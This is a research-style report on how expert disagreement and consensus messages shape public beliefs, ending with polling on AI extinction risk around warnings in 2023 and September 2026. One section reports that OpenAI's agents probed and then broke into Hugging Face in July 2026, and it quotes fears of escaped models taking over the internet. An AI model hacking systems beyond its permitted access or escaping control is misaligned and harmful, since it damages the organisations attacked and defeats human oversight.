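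When the dissenter was a specialist in the field, trust in the original scientist was 0.5 to 0.7 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, and belief in the claim was 0.3 to 0.7 points lower. Whether the dissenter had a vested interest made a small difference among the students and no clear overall difference in the other two samples. Readers in the third experiment noticed the vested interest, and rated their trust in those dissenters at 4.0, compared with 5.0 for the others. But they apparently still counted the objection, because they gave the original scientist no more credit.

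In experiments by Van Antwerpen and colleagues, trust in scientists was lower when a dissenter knew the field than when the dissenter did not. They conclude that disagreement from experts can damage trust, but their experiments can't quite show this because every item included a dissenter, so there was no undisputed version for comparison.

### When two estimates make people more alarmed

In most of these experiments, one side makes a claim and the other disputes it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi instead studied disputes in which both sides accept that a danger exists but disagree about its size. In an early survey, Viscusi and his colleagues (1991) told 646 adults in Greensboro, North Carolina, about an area they might move to. Two studies gave different figures for the risk of nerve disease or lymph cancer there.

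A simple way to describe how people combine two such figures is as a weighted average. If the lower estimate is *L* and the higher one is *H*, a person's own estimate is

*r* = *wH* + (1 − *w*)*L*.

Someone who considers the two sources equally reliable should set *w*, the weight on the higher estimate, at about one half. With estimates of 2 and 20 cases per thousand, that gives a combined estimate of 11. Setting *w* at 0.8 raises it to 16.4, although nothing in the evidence favours the higher figure.

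*Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information* (Viscusi, 1997) found that when sources disagree about a risk, people give far too much weight to the higher estimate, whether it comes from government or industry. People learned fairly sensibly from sources that agreed, but when sources diverged, people's judgements departed so far from the standard rules of probability that Viscusi called the departures extreme violations of rationality.

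Respondents gave more weight to the higher estimate whether it came from industry or government, which looks more like caution than suspicion of industry. If they had simply suspected industry of hiding dangers, a high estimate from a company should have impressed them more than a high one from the government, because the company would have been admitting something against its own interest. Viscusi, Magat and Hubert, in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, likewise found that people gave disproportionate weight to the higher estimate whatever its source, particularly when experts disagreed. Smokers responded to the information differently from non-smokers, which suggests that this tendency depends partly on the risks people already take.

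These results are compatible with Aklin and Urpelainen's. A scientist who says that a policy rests on poor evidence gives people a reason to doubt the danger, whereas one who puts the risk at 2 per thousand instead of 20 still confirms that the danger exists. The studies also measured different things, since Viscusi's respondents judged a risk to themselves and Aklin and Urpelainen's decided whether to support a public policy.

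### Why people prefer a vague range to a clash

People generally prefer two forecasters who both say "30% to 70%" to a pair in which one says 30% and the other 70%, even though both pairs convey about the same amount of uncertainty. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, demonstrated this in three studies and gave two explanations. Conflict makes people suspect that the sources are unreliable, and it forces them to disagree with at least one source, whereas with a shared vague answer they only have to live with the uncertainty.

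People strongly preferred vague sources to conflicting ones when the outcome was good, but split almost evenly when it was bad. When a bad outcome was very likely, they preferred conflicting sources, perhaps because the more optimistic source might be right. But they considered conflicting sources less credible whatever the outcome.

To measure the effect of conflicting advice, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, gave 100 British and American adults four decisions, such as whether to buy a new medicine, with advice from two bloggers. For half of the participants, both bloggers put the chance of success at 30–70%. For the other half, one said 30% and the other 70%. Average credibility was 41 out of 100 when the bloggers agreed and 24 when they conflicted. The team also measured the known chance of success that each person would accept in place of the uncertain option.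 It averaged 45% when the bloggers agreed and 38% when they conflicted, so the conflict made the option seem about seven percentage points worse.

In a second experiment, 195 people saw both kinds of advice about the medicine, and the team varied the advisers' occupation.

| Advisers | Credibility if they agree on a range | Credibility if they conflict | Equivalent known chance if they agree | Equivalent known chance if they conflict |
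|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 62 | 51 | 46% | 41% |
| Control group | 49 | 38 | 42% | 36% |
| Politicians | 41 | 26 | 36% | 31% |

Conflict lowered credibility in every row, but two doctors who contradicted each other were still about as credible and persuasive as the control group's advisers were when those advisers agreed. So people who already trust a profession may still listen to its members when they disagree. Over a third of participants did not rate the conflicting advisers as less credible, and these people were more trusting of others in general.

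A drop of 11 to 17 points in credibility is much larger than the negligible average that Guo and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Zhu's participants rated the people who contradicted each other, while many studies in the meta-analysis measured trust in a message, or in a scientist whose claim someone else disputed. People may also find it easier to distrust an unknown blogger than a scientist.

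Conflict aversion may matter less outside the laboratory, where people seldom choose between experts who disagree and experts who agree on a vague estimate. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting option when they compared it directly with an equivalent vague one. But their attitudes to the two were indistinguishable when they compared each with a smaller, certain reward. Zhu's first experiment found a difference without a direct comparison, so the question isn't settled.

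Disagreement among experts affects professionals too. In *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked American insurers to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. Insurers charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was well established. For floods and hurricanes, they charged even more when advisers disagreed than when advisers gave the same vague estimate, which resembles the cautious reaction Viscusi found. For fires, they tended to charge less when advisers disagreed, so disagreement doesn't always make professionals more cautious.

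### Disagreement during COVID-19

In May 2020, researchers asked 805 Australians to choose between two hypothetical COVID-19 treatments. For the first, two medical trials both gave a cure rate of 50%. For the second, some participants read that both trials gave a range of 35–65%, and others read that one trial found 35% and the other 65%. Other groups saw the same figures presented as the percentage of patients who would remain ill. Participants mostly preferred the treatment with the precise figure, and this preference was stronger when the trials of the other treatment conflicted. They also trusted conflicting trials less than trials that gave the same range.

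Other pandemic research is less clear. Guo and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hendriks and colleagues as a sign that presenting opposing scientific views can sometimes improve attitudes or credibility. In Guo and colleagues' own analysis, uncertainty of any kind slightly lowered credibility on health topics (*d* = −0.08) but not on the environment or technology. They also attribute a fall in trust in scientists, from 39% to 23% in Pew Research Center polls, to the uncertainty scientists faced as they learned about the virus. The polls can't establish that, because lockdowns, school closures or the bitter party dispute over masks in those years could also have reduced trust.

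Experts who conceal a dispute may avoid these harms for a while, but the experiments can't show what happens if the public finds out, because they compare a message that mentions uncertainty with one that doesn't, usually within a single sitting. Since open disagreement seems to reduce credibility only slightly on average, concealment would be worthwhile only if exposure were very unlikely or did little harm. Exposure was never unlikely during the pandemic, because thousands of scientists were posting online.

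Some indirect evidence suggests that candour can increase trust. In Gustafson and Rice's review, readers trusted scientists and journalists more when reports on cancer research mentioned the limits of the findings, and trust in earthquake scientists rose when they explained the limits of a risk estimate. But admitting a gap in one's own knowledge shows modesty, and readers may react differently when two scientists each say the other is wrong.

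### What could decide the direction

Reading about a scientific dispute can move people in opposite directions, depending on what they already believe. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment by Nan and Daily in which 338 students read about scientific disagreement over vaccine safety. Students who already supported vaccines became more supportive, and those who opposed them became less supportive. Each group could find a scientist to agree with. An average across the two groups would have shown little effect, even though both changed their views.

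How people react to expert disagreement also depends on what they think science is, because a dispute looks like a failure to those who expect certainty. In Rabinovich and Morton's experiment on climate research, people who saw science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty than people who saw it as a search for absolute truths.

The cost of acting probably matters too, though none of the experiments described here varied it directly. Viscusi's respondents could adopt the higher estimate at no cost, and insurers who adopt it pass the cost on to their customers. People can take a cheap precaution without working out which expert is right, but if a precaution means higher taxes or giving up a product, the lower estimate gives them a respectable reason to wait. Disagreement between two experts could therefore make people more worried about a danger without making them more willing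 to pay to reduce it.

Communicators have the most control over how they explain a dispute. Clarke and colleagues gave readers a caveat about vaccines and autism along with an account of how much evidence supported each side, and those readers believed that scientists were more certain and less divided. In two climate experiments from 2017, warning people about misleading tactics could keep false claims of dissent from lowering perceived consensus. News stories that quote two sides often omit this kind of context.

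Explaining why experts disagree may also help by protecting their credibility. Conflicting sources lose credibility, and when Zhu and colleagues offset that loss in their third experiment, the conflict did less to reduce people's willingness to choose the uncertain option. If that holds for real disputes, an expert who explains why a competent and honest colleague might reach a different estimate could limit the harm without pretending to agree.

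## Do consensus messages work for AI extinction risk?

It is unclear whether telling people what AI experts think about extinction makes them more worried, less worried or neither. We know of no formal experiment from 2023 to 2026 in which researchers showed people an expert survey, a signed statement or a split among experts on this subject and then measured belief, worry or policy support. The closest evidence is an informal poll in which the argument from expert opinion did worse than every other argument, possibly because people learned from it that experts were less pessimistic than they themselves were.

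### A poll in which expert opinion came last

In 2024 Grace and her co-author Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans on ten arguments for AI risk that the two had written up. According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each person first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate. An eleventh argument, used as a control, had the same introduction but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

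In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 points on average. The argument from expert opinion had the worst result of the eleven, below the one about music.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a version of the text, which says that AI researchers, forecasters and other specialists are best placed to judge the risk, and that the median members of these groups often put it at around "0.4% to 5%". The poll may have used slightly different wording, since one reader quotes only the 5%. Participants' first answers had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. As a commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out, people who start above 5% have a reason to lower their estimate when they learn that experts say 5%.

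Suppose that everyone moves a fraction *a* of the way from their own estimate *p* to the experts' figure *e*. The average change is then

*a*(*e* − mean of *p*).

Suppose people's estimates of the risk average 24%, and each person moves a tenth of the way toward the expert estimate they are given. Quoting an expert estimate of 5% would lower the average by 1.9 percentage points, although someone who started at 1% would rise to 1.4%. Quoting the mean from the 2024 survey of AI researchers, about 18%, would still lower the average by 0.6 points.

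The poll itself can't establish that this happened, because each argument had only about 45 readers in the main round. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average change for one argument would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way, more than twice the overall effect. Grace called the poll "small and scrappy". People also gave much lower probabilities when they chose a range from a set of buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider.

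Another commenter suspected that people state higher probabilities than they believe, because the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. In that case, the experts' figure may have corrected a careless answer without making anyone less worried. Grace and Young didn't ask about worry or policy.

### Experiments on other messages about AI

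Researchers have run larger experiments on warnings without figures on how many experts agree. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested news headlines on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with opening text about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing.

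The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The result on a ten-point version of the question was less certain, and it was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They found no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, which respondents considered more likely throughout. A short warning can therefore change opinion a little, but the experiments can't show what a count of experts would add.

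Researchers have tested *consensus* messages about AI too, but those messages promote AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments based on the gateway belief model. The messages raised support for AI research indirectly, by raising perceived consensus, which in turn led to more favourable beliefs and more hope. This is some evidence that people use expert agreement as a shortcut on AI as they do on climate change. However, the indirect effect comes from mediation analysis, so Kahan's objection to the climate studies applies here too. A message about extinction would also have to work through worry instead of hope.

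Even a message that changed beliefs might not lead people to act. In a message test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most. In a small pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These encouraging figures may overstate the effect, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the organiser wants and are poor judges of how much their own views have changed. The randomised headlines had much smaller effects.

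### An evening at Harvard

The most detailed before-and-after figures come from a public lecture in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might interpret human goals well because they learn from human data. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

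*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people, from an audience of about 180, who answered the same questions before and after the event. Kestin and Soares adapted their main question from the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, adding the assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" and offering seven ranges as answers. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

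| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject. It makes sense that newcomers moved most, since the others already knew the arguments. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people impressed by the talk may have underestimated how much they knew beforehand. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people.

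People who attend an evening talk about human extinction are not typical, and these attendees already put the risk at about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. There was also no control group, such as a similar audience that answered twice without hearing the talk. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely if people tended to raise their estimates as if they raised or lowered them at random. That rules out chance fairly well, but the ratio would be just as large if people had raised their estimates to please the speaker, who co-wrote the paper. Forty people who answered the first survey also have no matching response to the second, and some may have skipped it because they disliked the talk.

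The lecture was an hour-long argument about why AI might kill people, so it is at best indirect evidence about the effect of telling people how many experts agree. It does suggest that people who know little about the subject can change their estimates quickly.

### What the climate message has that an AI message lacks

The climate message is that scientists agree almost unanimously. In 2018, Chinn, Lane and Hart tested how readers respond to different levels of agreement among scientists. Readers who saw higher levels thought the science was more certain, and on non-political issues, greater perceived certainty was associated with more personal agreement and more support for policy. The social scientist Branden Johnson studied how people "count votes" in scientific disputes by varying the split from unanimity to an even division. The split changed how much agreement readers perceived, but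 had much less effect on their views about the topic.

These results are discouraging for a message such as "half of the AI researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance". Fifty-one per cent is close to the least agreement possible on a yes-or-no claim, and Aklin and Urpelainen found weaker support for environmental policy even when agreement fell from 98% to 80%. AI researchers agree more on some other claims. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, and in Field's smaller survey just over three quarters thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But both figures are below the 88% that Većkalov and colleagues suspected was too low to persuade people that climate change is a crisis.

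Partial agreement may matter differently for a danger than for a finding, though. Someone who hears that 51% of scientists accept a theory might reasonably treat it as unproven, but if half of a group of engineers gave at least a 10% chance that a bridge would collapse, most people would stay off it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a similar comparison using aircraft, and reports that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm. None of the experiments on counting votes directly tests how people respond to partial agreement about a danger.

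The climate message is also based on a settled finding, whereas any figure for AI extinction comes from forecasts that other experts publicly reject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey because he thought many of the questions took what he called the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American. A campaigner who quoted the survey could expect an opponent to quote Dietterich. In the climate research, even a misleading counter-message cancelled the gain in perceived consensus, and Dietterich's objection is much better founded than that message was.

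Readers may also doubt that a count of expert opinions in this field means much. In the comments on AI Impacts' list of arguments, one reader asked why expert opinion was the least compelling, and another replied that AI experts had a terrible record. He wrote that five years earlier, one could have argued from near-consensus that AI posed no extinction risk. The surveys partly contradict him, since the median answer to the question about long-run impacts was already 5% in 2016. His claim that experts' forecasts change greatly with the wording of the question is better supported.

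Low trust in AI scientists is another weakness of consensus messages, although it could help in some ways. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, and that these views did not improve between 2024 and 2025. Their strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences. People who think AI scientists are reckless may doubt their reassurances but might believe a warning that confirms what they already suspect. Views of AI scientists also depend less on politics, so a message about AI may provoke less partisan resistance than one about climate change.

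### Does the public underestimate expert concern?

The climate message relies on a consensus gap. To find out whether AI has a similar one, pollsters would have to ask people what share of AI researchers they think are worried, and compare their answers with a survey of researchers.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known comparison of the two groups, surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and also surveyed AI experts (1,013 of them, according to eWeek). It asked members of the public for their own opinions, not for their guesses about expert opinion, so it shows how far the two groups differ but not whether the public knows about the difference.

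The first two rows of the table give Pew's results as reported in *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), and eWeek reports the third. The fourth comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. The last two compare the AI Impacts poll of Americans with its surveys of AI researchers.

| Question | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
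| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 11% | 47% |
| Chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 (median) | 35% | 62% |
| Chance of extinction or disempowerment (median) | 11% | 5% in 2023, 10% in 2024 |
| Chance of extinction or disempowerment (mean) | 24% | 16% in 2023, 18% in 2024 |

The public is much more pessimistic than experts on Pew's questions. This may have little to do with extinction, since Axios reports that Americans were becoming more negative about AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. But experts give a higher probability than the public to an event with at least 50 deaths, so an accurate message about that risk could raise concern even if an accurate message about extinction lowered it.

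The public gives higher estimates of extinction and disempowerment risk than experts do, but the comparison is unreliable. The AI Impacts poll of Americans was small, and its question assumed that humanity develops very advanced AI, while the question for researchers did not. Karger's experiment with college graduates also showed that laypeople's estimates of such a small risk change enormously with the answer format.

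People who give a high probability of extinction from AI don't necessarily treat the risk as urgent. In a 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. In a YouGov poll from the same year, which Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that many of those who disagreed thought other threats were more imminent, 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 9% thought AI would remain under our control.

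The same accurate figure could therefore affect people in opposite ways. Suppose a man thinks worry about extinction is a fringe view and guesses that 5% of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Learning that half of the respondents in a large survey did so might make him take the risk more seriously. A woman who has followed the warnings in the news and guesses 90% would learn that experts are less alarmed than she thought. If the public contains similar numbers of both, average concern might barely change, and a campaigner could wrongly conclude that the message had no effect.

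There may also be little room to raise support for regulation, because support is already high. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three quarters of 2,000 American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. The institute campaigns on this issue, so its questions deserve some caution. A consensus message might still make support stronger or more durable, which a yes-or-no question would miss.

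### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could answer most of these questions by randomly assigning adults from a national sample to six groups.

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Control | An unrelated statement about experts, such as the one about dentists in the 27-country study |
| Share | About half of the AI researchers who answered a 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment |
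| Median | The median researcher in that survey gave a 10% chance |
| Split | The share message, plus the fact that a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more |
| Priority | 72% of the researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority |
| Argument | A short case for the risk that mentions no experts |

Comparing the share and median messages would show whether the form of the figure matters, and adding the split would show the effect of making disagreement visible. The argument group would show whether communicators do better by quoting experts or by explaining the experts' concerns.

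Before reading, participants would estimate how many researchers in a hundred give at least a 10% chance, which would measure the consensus gap. They would also give their own probability and rate their worry. Afterwards they would answer the same questions again and say whether they supported a specific policy with a stated drawback, such as a licensing rule that delays useful AI products by two years. The team could also offer a real petition, as Hoes and Gilardi did, because signing one takes slightly more commitment than ticking a box.

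Participants may repeat a number they have just read, or give the answers they think the researchers want. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* discusses both problems in the climate research. To limit them, the team could hide the AI questions among questions on other topics, skip the initial questions for some participants, and ask everyone again three weeks later.

The sample has to be large because the climate effects on worry and support were around a tenth of a standard deviation or smaller. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

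*n* = 2(2.58 + 0.84)²(1 − *r*²) / *d*².

Here *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between a person's answers before and after. The 2.58 sets a 1% risk of a false positive in each comparison, which is strict because the team would compare five messages with the control. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. With *d* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.7, each group needs about 1,200 people, or 7,200 across the six groups. If a quarter of participants drop out before the follow-up, the team would need to start with about 9,600, slightly fewer than Većkalov and colleagues recruited. To detect an effect half as large, it would need to start with about 38,000.

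The team should also analyse people who started above and below the experts' figure separately. Some of those who start very high will give a lower second answer whatever they read, so the team should compare participants with people in the control group who gave similar first answers. If a message moves two equal halves of the sample by 0.1 standard deviations in opposite directions, the effects differ by 0.2 standard deviations, which 1,200 people per group are enough to detect.

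The most awkward result would be if the median message lowered people's estimates of the risk while the share message raised their worry. Both messages accurately describe the same survey, so a communicator who knew their effects could choose the audience's reaction without saying anything false.

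## Has public opinion moved when AI experts gave warnings?

Americans worry more about AI than they did in 2022, but polls don't clearly show that experts' warnings are the reason. Prominent people in AI issued two big waves of warnings, in spring 2023 and September 2026. Researchers can treat each wave as a *natural experiment*, comparing people before and after an event the researchers didn't arrange. This works well only if a pollster asked the same question both times and little else happened in between. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare, since most surveys were done only once.

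### Spring 2023

In March 2023, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many AI researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for six months. Hinton left Google in May and began warning publicly about the technology. At the end of that month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

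YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", a question that closely matches these warnings.

| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

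The November 2023 figure is from YouGov (2023), whose answers are assumed to be listed in the usual order, from very concerned to not sure. MarketingProfs reported the 2024 figure, and the last two come from YouGov (2025).

The April respondents answered after the pause letter but before Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. By November concern had fallen three points, slightly more than random sampling error would explain. If the May warnings made people more worried about extinction, the increase didn't last until November. The April respondents had just answered two other questions in the same short poll, which may have affected their answers. All of these readings came after the pause letter, so they can't show whether the letter alarmed anyone.

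Concern did rise sharply in polling on a more general question. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. All the spring warnings fall in that period, but so do the first months of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. A teacher whose students were handing in machine-written essays, for example, could have become more concerned without hearing any expert's warning.

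By the end of 2024, YouGov's figure for concern about extinction had dropped to 36%, while Pew's figure for general concern about AI was still 51%. Most of the general concern therefore probably had other causes. YouGov's figure rose again by six points between March and June 2025, more than a year before the next wave of warnings. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so that rise is barely distinguishable from chance. But if it was real, concern can change by that much in three months without a new wave of warnings.

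### September 2026

*AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz) reports that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over fears that AI would wipe out humanity made headlines around the world. Hubinger then put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, and Hinton gave the BBC a similar estimate. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, disagreed, telling Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from such dangers, and President Trump called the warnings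 a hoax.

The warnings reached far more people than a consensus message usually does. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the pollster first asked the question in March.

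If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on that change is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 3.8 points.

A three-point rise could therefore easily be chance, but it could also be a real effect that the polls were too small to confirm. The larger effects of consensus messages on worry and support are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would raise a share from 40% to roughly 44%. Two polls of this size have only about an even chance of detecting a rise that large. Reuters/Ipsos would have needed to survey about 2,500 people each time for an 80% chance.

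Quinnipiac's readings are further apart and show no rise between March and September 2026. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in less than a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) reports that the pollster interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March. The figure at the end of September was 53%, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed. The large rise on this question therefore came before the warnings. This doesn't rule out an effect, because people may have become more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm in their daily lives.

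Two YouGov reports from the same month suggest that worry about AI was growing. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. Neither headline shows what caused the increase, and worry had been growing before then. In December 2025, 63% of the 1,001 voters in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier.

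### Why liberals moved and conservatives didn't

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about three in ten adults and moderates' views didn't change, concern in the whole population rose by only about five points.

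The 19-point rise among liberals in YouGov's polling took place over three years, so it doesn't show that the September warnings changed opinion. Pew Research Center found a rise of almost the same size in the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI, from 45% to 63%. Pew took its latest reading in June 2026, before the warnings and the July break-in at Hugging Face. Over the same three years, concern fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, so the overall figure was still 52%. The two pollsters asked different questions, but much of the liberal increase in YouGov's series had probably happened by the summer too.

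Democrats also became more worried about issues that have little to do with extinction. The share who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, but the Republican share hardly changed. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Democrats may have turned against AI partly because Trump promotes it and because data centres have become a campaign issue. Worry about extinction could have risen as part of that general shift.

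Even so, the warnings could have raised concern among some people. Liberals and conservatives heard the same experts, but conservatives also heard President Trump, whom they tend to trust, dismiss the danger. If the warnings worried liberals while Trump reassured conservatives, the result would look much like ordinary partisanship. In 2023, by contrast, concern rose about equally in both parties on Pew's question.

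### Warnings and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about two months before the warnings. Comparing a June poll with one from late September therefore measures the combined effect of the break-in, the warnings and other news. Reuters/Ipsos has the most useful timing because its August poll was taken after the break-in became public and before Coxon resigned. The three-point rise since August excludes people's first reaction to the break-in.

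The Politico poll can't separate the effect of expert warnings from the effect of news about the Hugging Face attack. The London firm Public First conducted the poll from 13 to 15 September, when news about the attack was still coming out. On 16 September, alongside its report on the poll, the Express Tribune ran a story that the agents had been probing Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the attack. The warnings were also partly about the same sort of event. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the poll, mentions Amodei's fear that a "swarm" of escaped models could take over the internet within six to twelve months, and it names the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the alarm.

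The warning and the break-in may also have strengthened each other. Suppose a woman would have ignored Coxon in June, and would have treated the break-in as just another hack if no expert had commented on it. Hearing about both worries her. She would not have worried without either one, so there is no correct way to divide the effect between them.

People who follow AI news already differ from those who don't, so comparing people who followed the warnings with people who missed them wouldn't isolate the warnings' effect. In the 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. The type of worry might be more informative. In October 2026, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is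 bad for society, oppose more data centers*. It would help separate the causes if the hacking figure alone had jumped after July and the extinction figure alone had jumped after the warnings, but the report gives no earlier figures for either.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center is well placed to do better. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes core questions that the center asked 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, finishing within days of the break-in. The two surveys give a trend from before the warnings. A third survey with the same questions would show whether opinion had departed from that trend, but not how much of the departure was due to the break-in.

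### How wording can create a trend

In a YouGov poll for Yahoo in October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the Politico poll of September 2026, the figure was 63%, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). This difference may not reflect a rise in concern after the warnings, because several other pollsters asked about much the same danger within a few months and got results much more than ten points apart.

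| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo | October 2025 | At least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, 2,064 adults | 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
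| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

Differences between the questions are a simpler explanation for these results than fear of extinction halving, nearly tripling and then halving again within a year. People can call a risk "moderate" while thinking it probably won't happen, and they can be "somewhat concerned" about something very unlikely because it would be so bad. A contributor to the discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* made this complaint about YouGov's concern question. In another poll, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were still concerned.

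The Politico result also depends on which answers the reader counts. In the full results, reported in Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a serious risk, 26% a moderate one, 15% a very low one and 7% none, while 15% didn't answer. Counting only the top two answers gives 37%, close to the 33% who chose "high risk" in the ABC poll.

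### Worry, priority and support for policy

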